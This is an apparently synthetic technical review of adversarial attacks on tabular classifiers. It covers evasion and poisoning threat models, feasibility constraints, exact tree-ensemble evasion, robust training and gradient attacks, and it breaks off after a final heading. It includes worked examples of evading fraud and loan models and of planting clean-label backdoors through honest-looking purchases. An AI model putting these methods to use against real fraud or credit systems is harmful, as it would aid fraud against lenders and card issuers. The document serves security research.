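# Adversarial attacks on tabular machine-learning classifiers: the main attack families and their assumptions

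## Tables, classifiers and what an attacker is assumed to know and control

An adversarial attack on a tabular classifier is a deliberate change to data that makes the classifier give a row of a table the wrong label. Lenders use these classifiers to score applicants, payment companies to stop fraud, hospitals to support diagnosis and network operators to spot intruders. In most of these settings, somebody gains from a wrong label. Research deals mainly with two families of attack. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a row that an existing classifier is about to label. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the labelled rows that a model learns from, or uses when it predicts, so that its later predictions are wrong.

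Evasion and poisoning both predate the work on images that made them well known. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the evasion of simple spam filters to 2004 and the first known poisoning attack, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers, credits Ballet and colleagues with the first attack designed for tabular data in general, in 2019.

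### Rows, labels and the classifiers under attack

A row describes one case, such as a card payment. Each column holds one feature of the case, which can be a number (the amount), a category (the card brand) or a yes/no value. The label is the answer the classifier has to predict, here "fraud" or "legitimate". Many models accept only numbers, so engineers often use one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. In the notation below, x is a row, y its true label and f the classifier.

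Most classifiers compute a score and then use it to assign a label. A fraud classifier, for example, labels a payment "fraud" if its score reaches a threshold and "legitimate" otherwise. An attacker whose payment scores 0.62 against a threshold of 0.5 only needs to push the score below 0.5, even if the payment still looks suspicious.

Logistic regression is the simplest model that attackers face. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate how much a change in any feature would change the sum.

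A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the amount is above 100.50, and ends in a leaf that holds a prediction. Tree ensembles combine many trees. A random forest averages trees grown on random samples of the data, while XGBoost adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. An ensemble's score stays flat until a feature crosses one of the thresholds, and then jumps. Dyrmishi and colleagues imagine a fraudster who gets a payment through by changing the amount from 100 to 101 euros. If a tree splits at 100.50, this change sends the row to a different leaf.

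Neural networks pass the row through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. Their scores change smoothly enough for an attacker with full access to compute the gradient, which shows how to adjust the features slightly to change the score fastest. The multilayer perceptron is the basic design, while TabNet and TabTransformer were designed for tables. Tree ensembles often beat neural networks on tabular data, but Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, found that five recent network designs performed about as well as XGBoost in the applications they tested.

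A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN or TabICL, is a network pretrained on many tables. It predicts the label of a new row from labelled rows supplied alongside it, called the context, without retraining for the task. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) treat the context as a separate point of attack.

### A fraud detector from data collection to prediction

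To build a fraud detector, a card issuer first collects past payments and labels them as fraudulent or legitimate. Fraud is rare. In one dataset used in *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on fraud and credit-risk models, 0.17% of the 284,807 card payments are fraudulent. A detector that called every one of these payments legitimate would be right 99.83% of the time but would catch no fraud. *FraudBench* therefore ranks models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between the share of alarms that are real frauds and the share of frauds that raise an alarm.

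The issuer then turns each payment into a row. Some features, such as the amount, come from the purchaser, while others, such as the account's history or an internal risk score, come from the issuer's own systems. The training algorithm fits a model to most of the rows, and the issuer tests the model on rows held back from training. If the results are good enough, the detector goes live. For each new payment, the system computes a row, the model scores it, and the payment goes through or is blocked. The issuer may later retrain the model on the payments that have come in since.

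Poisoning attacks take place during data collection or training. According to *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), they are possible because many organisations cannot afford to collect and label all their data in a controlled setting, so they use outside data or have another company train the model. Retraining also allows poisoning, since an attacker's payments can end up among the labelled rows.

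Cinà and colleagues separate three kinds of poisoning by their effect. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers overall accuracy, for instance by flipping labels, and the issuer has a fair chance of noticing it when checking the model on clean held-out rows. Targeted poisoning leaves accuracy high but makes the model misclassify one or a few rows that the attacker picked in advance. Backdoor poisoning also leaves ordinary predictions almost unchanged, but teaches the model to give a particular label to any row containing a certain feature pattern, called the trigger.

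In the NIST taxonomy, backdoors are the only attacks that need control of both the training data and the row to be classified. Suppose a fraudster makes a few dozen honest purchases with an odd combination of amount and merchant type, and the issuer records them as legitimate. If the model learns to associate that combination with legitimate purchases, the fraudster later gives stolen-card payments the same combination. This is a clean-label attack because the labels on the poisoned rows are correct. Vassilev and colleagues consider clean-label attacks more realistic than attacks with false labels, but note that they usually need more poisoned rows.

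Evasion happens only after training, when the model is fixed. The fraudster changes any fields a purchaser can change before the payment reaches the model, but does not alter the training data.

### Goal, knowledge, powers and limits

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows, can do and cannot do. Without one, a success rate means little, because an attack that works for someone with a copy of the model may be useless to someone who sees only "approved" or "declined". Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Their scheme has no separate category for the attacker's limits, but tabular data should have one because so much depends on which fields the attacker can change.

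The NIST taxonomy lists three broad attacker goals: stopping a system from being useful (an availability attack), making it produce the predictions the attacker wants (an integrity attack), and extracting private information about the data or the model (a privacy attack). Evasion, targeted poisoning and backdoors are integrity attacks, while indiscriminate poisoning is an availability attack. Privacy attacks are a separate subject.

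In evasion, an untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. The two goals are the same for a detector with two labels, because each row has only one wrong label. In poisoning, "targeted" instead means that the attacker wants specific rows misclassified.

An attacker's assumed knowledge ranges from complete to almost none. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture, its parameters and, in the NIST definition, the training data. Few fraudsters have this access, but studying it shows how a model performs in the worst case.

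Black-box attackers differ in how much of the model's output they can see. In a score-based attack, the attacker can submit rows and see scores, and so can estimate the gradient by changing a feature slightly and checking whether the score falls. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only labels and has to search for the boundary where the label changes. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues, though submitting that many test payments could attract attention to a fraudster.

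An attacker who sees neither scores nor labels can still train a surrogate model on similar data, attack the surrogate with full access, and hope that the adversarial examples transfer to the target. Some transfer attacks require more access. Nassiri and colleagues train their surrogates to imitate the target's output probabilities, so their attacker needs the target's scores even though the attack itself runs on the surrogate.

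The label "grey-box" covers everything between white-box and black-box, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. For grey-box attacks on tables, knowledge of the features often matters most. In credit scoring, as Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy point out, the applicant controls some features, while the lender computes others internally, out of the applicant's sight. A study can assume that the attacker has no access to the model but still knows every column, how it is scaled and the rules that connect the columns. Papers that call their attack black-box may make this assumption too, so it is worth checking.

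The NIST taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities. Most attacks on tables rely on three of them: control of some training data, control of the row to be classified, and the ability to query the model. Two others, control of the model's parameters and control of its source code, matter mainly when someone else trains the model or supplies the software. The sixth, "label limit", is actually a restriction, under which the attacker can influence poisoned rows but not their labels, as in a clean-label attack.

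Other limits include the number of queries, the share of training rows the attacker can corrupt, and the size and kind of change allowed to a row. For poisoning, the budget is usually a percentage. The smallest non-zero budget that Nassiri and colleagues tried was 0.5%, or ten poisoned rows among 2,000.

### The evasion problem and its distances

Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, a system for attacking neural networks on tables, state the evasion problem in a form that fits nearly all the work on the subject. Given a row x with true label y, find a change d such that

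f(x + d) ≠ y, the size of d ≤ B, and x + d is feasible.

The condition on the label defines a successful attack. For a targeted attack, f(x + d) must equal the label the attacker wants. The perturbation budget B keeps the new row close to the old one, and feasibility requires the new row to obey the rules of the table.

Researchers measure the size of d in several ways. For example, an online order might have three features: an amount of 500 euros, 2 items, and a purchase time of 14:00. The attacker changes the amount to 200 euros and the number of items to 6, and leaves the time unchanged. In raw units, d = (−300, 4, 0). If amounts run from 0 to 1,000 and items from 0 to 10, dividing each change by its feature's range gives d = (−0.3, 0.4, 0).

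- The L0 distance counts the features that changed. Here it is 2.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The L-infinity distance is the largest single change, 0.4.

Distances depend heavily on how the features are scaled. In raw units the L2 distance is just over 300 and the L-infinity distance is exactly 300, so the change in the number of items adds almost nothing to the first and nothing to the second. Ben-Tov and colleagues divide by the range, as in this example. Zeng and colleagues divide by the standard deviation, so a budget of 0.1 in their benchmark means a tenth of a standard deviation. The same budget on the same table may therefore allow quite different changes in two papers.

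The choice of distance also determines what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1 on range-scaled features, the attacker can shift every feature by up to a tenth of its range, which here means 100 euros, one item and a little over two hours. An L0 budget of 1 instead lets the attacker change a single feature by any amount. Ben-Tov and colleagues use both measures. They cap the size of each change and then reduce the number of features changed, arguing that each altered feature requires separate work from the attacker.

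These distances are a poor fit for categorical features. Switching a one-hot encoded card brand changes one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the L-infinity distance is 1 however similar the brands are. A budget of 0.1 on those columns would forbid the switch, so Ben-Tov and colleagues apply their cap only to features with an order. The distances also don't measure what a change would cost in money. Zeng and colleagues describe their budget as a stress test and leave monetary costs to future work.

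### Which rows count as feasible

Three kinds of constraint decide whether a changed row is feasible, and a loan application has examples of each.

Mutability constraints specify which features the attacker can change. In the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, a borrower can influence the loan amount, stated income, purpose and term, but cannot edit credit bureau records. An attack usually enforces these constraints with a mask that blocks changes to the features the attacker cannot change.

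Structural constraints apply to one feature at a time. For example, an age must be a whole number between, say, 0 and 120, and a card cannot be partly Visa and partly Mastercard. An attack that treats one-hot columns as ordinary numbers can easily produce an invalid mix of the two card types.

Relation constraints tie features together. For a loan of L at a monthly interest rate r over t months, the monthly instalment has to be

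L · r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1).

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. An attacker who lowers the amount to 9,000 and keeps the rate and term must also lower the instalment to 298.93, or the lender's software can reject the application before it reaches the model. For a version of this loan data, *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) identifies 94 boundary conditions, 19 immutable features and 10 relations between features.

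Mutability differs from the rest because it concerns what the attacker can change rather than whether the row is valid. An application with a better credit history is valid, but this borrower has no way of producing it. Zeng and colleagues therefore treat validity and capability as separate questions.

The constraints stem from the difference between the feature space and the problem space. The feature space contains the rows of numbers and categories that a model takes as input. The problem space contains the real payments, web pages, programs or people that the rows describe. A fixed procedure turns each real object into a row, but often no procedure turns a row back into an object. Ben-Tov and colleagues illustrate this with a detector of phishing pages. One feature records whether a page uses a "mailto" link, so if an attack sets it to 0.5, the row matches no possible page. A page also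 cannot have 100% of its links empty and 20% leading to other sites.

Every real object yields a row that satisfies the true constraints. But a researcher's list may omit some of these constraints, so a row can satisfy the whole list and still match nothing in the world. Ben-Tov and colleagues call a set of constraints sound if it allows only genuine rows and complete if it allows all of them. They measure both properties approximately, because nobody can list every genuine row. Once a phisher has a good row, they have to build a page that has those values and still deceives visitors. Attacks that work directly on real objects avoid having to translate a row back into an object, but somebody has to design new ones for each domain.

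### Measuring success

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered rows that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack. The two can differ widely. In tests on loan data by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, a TabTransformer with ordinary training had a clean accuracy of 69.5% and a robust accuracy of 7.9%. Another network, STG, had a slightly lower clean accuracy of 66.4% but a robust accuracy of 53.6%. Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack and budget, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

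A model can also appear robust because the attack does not apply to it. XGBoost has no usable gradients, so Zeng and colleagues do not count its results under their gradient attack as evidence of robustness. They evaluate it with attacks that only need to query the model.

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that produce the wrong label the attacker wanted. It and robust accuracy don't always add up to 100%, because they can have different denominators. For example, if a detector labels eight of ten payments correctly before any attack, and the attacker tries those eight and succeeds on four, then four of the ten payments still get the right label and robust accuracy is 40%. The attack success rate is 50%, because four of the eight attempts succeeded.

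Papers measure attack success differently. Nassiri and colleagues attack only rows that the model first classified correctly, as in this example. Ben-Tov and colleagues divide the number of wrong predictions after the attack by the number of all test rows. On the ten payments that gives six out of ten, or 60%. This rate and robust accuracy add up to 100%, but the rate includes two mistakes that the detector made without any attack. Zeng and colleagues count "flips", meaning predictions that differ from the model's earlier prediction. With two labels, a flip on a row that the model had misclassified corrects the prediction.

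Evaluations need to measure feasibility separately from the drop in model performance. In one test on loan data by Zeng and colleagues, an attack that ignored the constraints cut the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.308 to 0.105, but only about one in a thousand of the flipped rows was a valid loan application. A feasible success rate counts a row only if it both fools the model and satisfies the constraints.

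Evaluating a poisoning attack requires two figures. For a backdoor, the success rate is the share of rows containing the trigger that the classifier assigns the attacker's label. Clean accuracy, measured on ordinary rows, shows whether the victim would notice a problem.

The table below sets out what each family usually assumes. Individual studies depart from it in both directions.

| Attack family | When the attacker acts | Access to the model | What the attacker controls |
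|---|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | Prediction | Full | Mutable features of the row |
| Score-based evasion | Prediction | Repeated queries that return scores | Mutable features of the row |
| Decision-based evasion | Prediction | Repeated queries that return labels | Mutable features of the row |
| Transfer evasion | Prediction | None, or queries to train a surrogate | Mutable features of the row; similar data |
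| Indiscriminate poisoning | Training | None for plain label flipping; often full for optimised rows | Some training rows, usually with their labels |
| Targeted poisoning | Training | Full, or a surrogate | Some training rows, often without their labels |
| Backdoor | Training and prediction | Often none | Some training rows, usually with their labels; the trigger features of the later row |
| Clean-label backdoor | Training and prediction | None to full | Features of some training rows, not their labels; the trigger features of the later row |
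| Context poisoning | Before prediction, without retraining | Often none | Labels, features or choice of the context rows; for a backdoor, also the trigger features of the later row |

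## Mathematical results on the smallest change that succeeds

For some classifiers, researchers can calculate the smallest change that evades the model instead of searching for one that works. A proof that no evading row lies within a certain distance rules out every attack within that distance, including attacks not yet invented, whereas an attack that fails may only have been weak. The calculation takes a few lines for a linear classifier but can take a computer hours for a tree ensemble. The result holds only for the distance measure and constraints used in the calculation.

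### The smallest change for a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes a score s = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant, and takes the label from the sign of s. Logistic regression with a threshold of 0.5 works this way. Suppose s is positive. A change d shifts the score by w·d, so the row reaches the boundary when w·d = −s. Among all changes of a given straight-line length, the one that points directly against w lowers the score most, by ‖w‖₂ (the length of w) per unit of distance. The smallest L2 change therefore has size

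s / ‖w‖₂, reached at d = −s·w / ‖w‖₂²,

and any step beyond it flips the label.

Other distances change only the divisor. Under L-infinity, the attacker moves every feature by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the score, so the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights. Under L1, which adds up the absolute changes, the best attack changes only the feature with the largest absolute weight, and the divisor is that absolute weight.

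For a linear classifier with weights of 3 and 4 and a score of 1, the smallest changes that bring the score to 0 are 1/5 under L2, 1/7 under L-infinity and 1/4 under L1. Constraints make them larger. If the attacker can change only the feature with weight 3, all three become 1/3. If the two features must add up to a fixed total, the attacker has to lower one by as much as they raise the other. Adding 1 to the first feature and subtracting 1 from the second lowers the score by 1, so the smallest L2 change is √2, about seven times the unconstrained value.

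### Three trees and a loan applicant

This method fails for tree ensembles because their scores have no slope to follow. Imagine a lender that adds up three one-split trees, with money in thousands of euros:

- +1 if income is at least 30, otherwise −1
- +1 if debt divided by income is below 0.4, otherwise −1
- +0.5 if the applicant has at least 2 accounts, otherwise −0.5

The lender approves the loan if the sum is positive. An applicant with an income of 29, a debt of 13.05 and 3 accounts has a debt ratio of 0.45 and scores −1 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5. Raising the income to 29.5 does not change the score. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where the score jumps and the gradient is undefined.

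The applicant is nevertheless close to approval. Raising the income from 29 to 30 switches the first tree to +1. It also lowers the debt-to-income ratio to 13.05/30 = 0.435, which is still too high for the second tree, but the sum is now +0.5. If the applicant cannot change the income, lowering the ratio enough requires the debt to drop below 0.4 × 29 = 11.6, a fall of just over 1.45, which also gives +0.5.

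An attack that did not enforce the relation between the columns would lower the ratio from 0.45 to just under 0.4 and leave income and debt unchanged, producing a row that no applicant could have. The smallest change for these three trees is therefore about 0.05, 1 or 1.45, depending on which constraints the attack enforces.

### Finding the optimal evasion of a tree ensemble

The thresholds in a tree ensemble divide each feature into a finite number of intervals, and changing a feature within an interval doesn't change the score. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) uses this fact to turn evasion into a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. General-purpose software can solve such programs. The attacker needs full knowledge of the trees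 and, without it, has to query the model.

Each threshold test gets a variable that is 1 if the test is true. Tests on the same feature must be consistent. If one tree tests whether income is below 30 and another whether it is below 40, the first variable cannot exceed the second, because an income below 30 is also below 40. Each leaf also gets a variable. The leaf variables in each tree must add up to 1, and a leaf's variable can be 1 only if every test on the path to it has the outcome that leads to that leaf. The ensemble's score is the sum, over all leaves, of each leaf's value times its variable, and another constraint requires this score to fall on the other side of the decision threshold.

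The distance depends on the interval chosen for each feature. If the feature's original value lies in that interval, it can stay unchanged. Otherwise, the smallest change moves it to the nearest edge of the interval. The distance each interval adds can therefore be computed in advance, which makes the L0, L1 and squared L2 distances weighted sums of the test variables. The L-infinity distance needs one extra variable for the largest change.

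For the loan model, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be 1 when income is below 30, the ratio is below 0.4 and accounts are below 2. The applicant starts at p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0, p₃ = 0. To change as few features as possible, the program is

minimise (1 − p₁) + p₂ + p₃, subject to 0.5 − 2p₁ + 2p₂ − p₃ > 0.

The program has two solutions with objective value 1: setting p₁ to 0, which raises the income, or setting p₂ to 1, which edits the ratio. Ruling out the impossible edit requires variables for income and debt, which turn the second test into the linear condition debt < 0.4 × income. Kantchelian and colleagues allow for such additions and give the constraint for one-hot columns as an example.

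### Why the exact answer can take so long

The program grows in proportion to the ensemble, but solving it can still be very slow. Kantchelian and colleagues prove this using 3-SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each made of three alternatives. They build one tree per clause. With n clauses, a tree outputs +1 if its clause is true and −n if it is false. The total is n when every clause is true, but a single false clause lowers it to −1 or less. A method that could always find a row with a positive score when one exists would therefore solve 3-SAT. This makes the problem NP-complete, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The result holds for any choice of distance because finding any evading row at all is already hard.

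This result does not apply to simpler models. In a single tree, each leaf corresponds to a box of feature values, so the smallest successful change is the distance from the row to the nearest box with the wrong label. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that finding it takes time linear in the number of leaves. For sums of one-split trees, like the loan model, the difficulty depends on how distance is measured. Under L-infinity, each feature can use the full budget independently of the others, and Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) compute the exact worst case for T trees in time proportional to T log T in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*. Under L0, the attacker picks the features that lower the score most. Under L1 or L2, the features share one budget. Wang and colleagues show that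 choosing which thresholds to cross is then as hard as the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit, and so NP-complete. The fast methods also require features that vary independently, which the loan model's income and debt ratio do not.

Solving times for models trained on real data need not be as long as in the worst case, but they still rise quickly with model size. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that they grew exponentially, or as a large polynomial, with both the depth and the number of trees, on data that included census incomes, German credit records and fraud.

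Kantchelian and colleagues therefore offer a faster, approximate method for changing the label by altering few features. At each step it makes the single-feature change that moves the score furthest towards the wrong label, and it stops when the label flips. To find that change, it passes through each tree once and skips any branch that would require altering two features. On the loan model it succeeds in one step. In general it can alter more features than necessary, for instance when two changes help only in combination, so the change it finds is an upper limit on the smallest change.

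Testing a model usually means attacking thousands of rows, and later work saves time by reusing the results of earlier attacks. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) found that successful attacks on a given ensemble keep changing the same few features. In the two datasets they plot, fewer than 10% of the features were changed in more than 5% of the adversarial examples. Their "pruned" search uses a few hundred rows to identify the frequently changed features, then holds the others fixed and deletes the branches that become unreachable. Any evasion it finds also works on the full ensemble. If it finds none, one may still exist, so a "mixed" search then runs the full method and keeps that method's guarantee.

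Across ten datasets, most of them tabular, the pruned search sped up the exact attack on XGBoost by a factor of 2.4 to 6.6, and the mixed search by a factor of 1.6 to 5.5. Across all experiments, the pruned search missed an existing evasion for 6.4% of rows on average. Random forests remained much harder to attack. On road-safety data, the full exact attack on 10,000 rows took about ten minutes for XGBoost and nearly six hours for a random forest. These attacks could change any feature within the distance limit, so the timings are weak evidence of how long attacks would take under realistic constraints.

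### What a guarantee covers

Kantchelian and colleagues tested their exact method on images rather than tables. The models had to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, a task chosen partly because pixels can vary independently. The boosted trees and the random forest misclassified at most 0.25% of test images, yet they were the easiest models to evade under all four distances. Part of that gap may come from the method, because the researchers had only heuristic attacks for the neural network and the support vector machine, and these can overstate the smallest change. But the trees were also easier to evade than the linear models, for which the smallest changes were exact. Of the linear models, the one whose training favoured a few large weights was easier to evade than the one with evenly spread weights, as the formulas above would suggest.

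Ten years later, the same program gave almost the opposite result on tabular data. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) applied it to intrusion detectors that classify flows, which are statistical summaries of network connections. The attacker could alter 42 of 82 features, but had to keep integer features as integers and minimum, mean and maximum values in order. With a budget that lets a typical feature roughly double, the solver proved that at least 99.8% of the sampled attack flows could not evade the random forest, and that practically none could evade XGBoost. With a budget that allows a typical fivefold change, the figures were still at least 98.8% and 99.3%, respectively. Zaro suggests, but did not test, that many splits use features this attacker cannot change. If so, the limits on which features can change account for much of the robustness, and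 brittleness on images, where the attacker can change any pixel, is a poor guide to robustness on tabular data.

A proof that no row within the budget evades the model holds even if the list of constraints is incomplete, because the proof already covers every feasible row within the budget. An attack that relies on an incomplete list can easily produce infeasible rows. Zaro found that 74% to 93% of the flows altered by faster attacks broke arithmetic rules, such as bytes per second equalling total bytes divided by duration.

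The proof guarantees nothing if the real attacker can do more than the threat model allows. An intruder can switch to a different kind of attack, which may involve changes much larger than any small budget permits. When Zaro left one family of attacks out of the training data and then tested on it, average detection fell to 76.2% for the random forest and 40.2% for XGBoost.

The assumed distance is the weakest part of these results. In the loan example, raising the income by 1 counts as a smaller change than cutting the debt by 1.45. But the applicant may have to forge a payslip to raise the stated income, while repaying 1,450 euros is legal and makes the loan safer. A distance does not reflect this difference unless somebody builds it in. Protection under one distance also does not carry over to another. Kantchelian and colleagues hardened their boosted trees by adding evading images to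 the training data in each round, using attacks that could change up to 28 pixels. The new model was much harder to evade than the original when they counted changed pixels, but easier to evade under L1, L2 and L-infinity.

### Treant: training trees against a specified attacker

One response is to replace the distance with a list of changes the attacker can make. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker by a set of rewriting rules and a total budget. Each rule names a feature, the values to which it applies, the range of permitted changes and how much of the budget it uses. In the paper's census data, a person can add up to 2,000 dollars to their capital gains for 50 units of the budget, or up to four weekly working hours for 100. Rules can limit a feature to changes in one direction and can apply to categorical features. Features without a rule stay fixed.

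Treant uses these rules while it grows each tree. Ordinary training chooses the split with the smallest loss, a measure of prediction error. Treant instead chooses the split with the smallest loss after the attacker has changed every training row in the most damaging way the budget allows. For a proposed split, it separates the rows into those that always go left, those that always go right and those the attacker can send either way. It then chooses the leaf values that minimise the total loss, assigning each row in the last group to whichever leaf gives it the larger loss.

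The paper gives an example with seven rows whose target values are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The attacker can push only the row with target 0 across the threshold. Ordinary training puts that row on the left and sets the leaf values to −1 and 2. The squared error is 2, but it rises to 5 if the attacker pushes the row to the right. With Treant, the leaf values are −1.5 and 1.6, and the worst-case error is 3.7.

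Growing the tree further can undo this gain. In the example, the best-looking split of the right-hand leaf makes leaving the row on the left more damaging, and the loss under attack rises to 3.75. Treant therefore adds constraints so that a new split never gives the attacker a reason to change which side a row falls on. With these constraints, the same split lowers the loss to 3.

Calzavara and colleagues tested forests of these trees on census, wine and credit-card data against an attacker who tries every relevant combination of rules. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. On the credit data at the largest budget, Treant reached 0.744, against 0.622 for the hardening method of Kantchelian and colleagues. Treant's rules make the assumptions about the attacker explicit, but those assumptions are open to question. The credit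 attacker can alter repayment status, bill amounts and the credit limit, though the bank would normally keep these records. Each rule also changes only one feature, so a rule that raised the loan applicant's income would not recompute the debt ratio.

### How many labels must change to flip one prediction

A similar question for poisoning is how few training labels an attacker must change before the model gives one chosen row the wrong label. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, study this for an attacker who knows only that the victim will train some linear classifier. They define robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the chosen row the label the attacker wants. Computing this number means finding a linear classifier that gives the chosen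 row that label and disagrees with as few of the original training labels as possible.

Gupta and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete using the vertex cover problem, which is to pick as few points in a network as possible so that every link touches at least one of them. They turn points and links into training rows so that the labels to be flipped correspond to the points to be picked. As printed, the construction works only for classifiers without the constant b, because a sufficiently negative b fits all the rows without any flips. Adding enough rows of zeros with positive labels repairs the construction by stopping b from going negative.

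The exact number is impractical to compute for large tables, so the researchers calculate lower and upper bounds. For the lower bound, they split the training data into small parts, solve each part exactly with a mixed-integer program and add up the results. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the chosen row with the desired label, train a classifier and count how many of the original labels it gets wrong.

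The two bounds can be far apart. On a loan dataset with 11,200 training rows, the average lower bound was 111 labels and the average upper bound was 3,548. On census data with 80,136 rows, the averages were 87 and 2,542, and the lower bound was zero for at least half of the chosen rows. Flipping the labels behind the upper bound does not guarantee success, because training may produce a different classifier from the one the attacker intended. After retraining, the chosen row got the desired label 93% of the time on the loan data and 33% of the time on the census data.

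The lower bound does not guarantee safety, because the definition requires a classifier that fits every label. Suppose six applicants, listed in order of income, are labelled refused, refused, approved, refused, approved, approved. No income threshold fits all six labels, so the definition requires at least one change even if the trained model already gives the attacker the desired answer. Linear classifiers make many mistakes on real data, so a large share of the counted changes may have nothing to do with the attack.

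An attacker who knows the model and its loss function can sometimes succeed with far fewer changes. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) estimate how each label influences a prediction, and they report that relabelling under 2% of the training data could always flip it. Gupta and colleagues could not confirm this, because the method worked for every chosen row in only two of their 15 datasets. On the loan data it worked for 60% of the rows, with an average of 42 labels changed, well below the average lower bound of 111. The two averages cover different sets of rows, but the comparison shows why the bound should not reassure a lender.

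For some known training methods, the exact minimum number of label flips is easy to find. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) considers models whose score is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that do not depend on those labels. Examples are kernel regression and ridge regression, a common way to fit a linear classifier. Each label makes a fixed contribution to the score, and flipping the label reverses that contribution. If four labels contribute 4, 3, 2 and −1, the score is 8. Flipping the largest contribution brings it to 0 and flipping the next brings it to −6, so the minimum is two. When there are two possible labels, sorting the contributions is enough to find the minimum for any row. The paper's experiments used images, but this argument uses no property of images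 and applies equally to tables. It assumes that the attacker changes only labels and that every label is equally hard to change.

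## Experiments in which the attacker can read the whole model

The exact methods above suit linear models and trees. For neural networks trained on tabular data, researchers mostly attack the model and count how many altered rows it misclassifies. Many of these experiments give the attacker white-box access, which lets the attacker compute the model's gradients. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of robustness than a proof, especially since attacks borrowed from image research have often performed poorly on tabular data.

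An attacker who can read the model may not know the table's constraints. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) treats access to the model, access to the training data and knowledge of the constraints as three separate assumptions. Its strongest attacker has all three.

### Projected gradient descent on one row

Most white-box attacks build on projected gradient descent (PGD), a method from image research. It uses the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction moves away from the true label. The attacker repeats four steps:

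1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every feature of the row.
2. Move every feature a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the row now lies outside the perturbation budget, replace it with the nearest row inside. This is the projection.
4. Stop if the model gives the wrong label. Otherwise start again from the new row.

With an L-infinity budget, one round is

x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇L)),

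where α is the step size and Π the projection. Suppose a fraudulent order has an amount at 0.50 of its range and an item count at 0.20, the step is 0.04 and the budget is 0.1. If the loss rises as the amount falls and the count grows, the first two rounds give (0.46, 0.24) and (0.42, 0.28). The third would give (0.38, 0.32), so the projection returns the row to (0.40, 0.30). In a neural network the gradient changes from place to place, and later rounds can reverse earlier ones.

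Two related attacks appear in the experiments below. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step as large as the budget allows. DeepFool treats the network as linear near the current row and applies the smallest-change formula for a linear classifier. It repeats this from each new row until the label flips.

### What goes wrong on a table

PGD works best on features that share a scale and vary independently, as pixels roughly do. When Ben-Tov and colleagues ran it against a multilayer perceptron that detects phishing pages, it made the model misclassify every test row, but only 0.3% of the altered rows satisfied the rules the researchers had mined from the data.

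A step of 1 barely changes the length of a URL but covers the whole range of a proportion, so the attack needs a separate step size for each feature. A mask can stop the attack from changing features that must stay fixed. Whole numbers and categories are harder to handle, because rounding a fractional value to a valid one can undo the evasion.

Relations between columns cause the most difficulty. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) writes each rule as an inequality, g(x) ≤ b. A rule that one column equals the sum of two others needs two such inequalities, and only rows on a surface satisfy both. PGD moves each column separately, so it almost never lands exactly on that surface. Other rules, such as "if the URL contains 'http', it contains a slash", have no useful gradient.

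*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes several attempts to build such rules into gradient attacks, mostly by adapting image attacks. One of them, FENCE, groups features into families so that changing one feature also updates those that depend on it.

### Weighting features by importance

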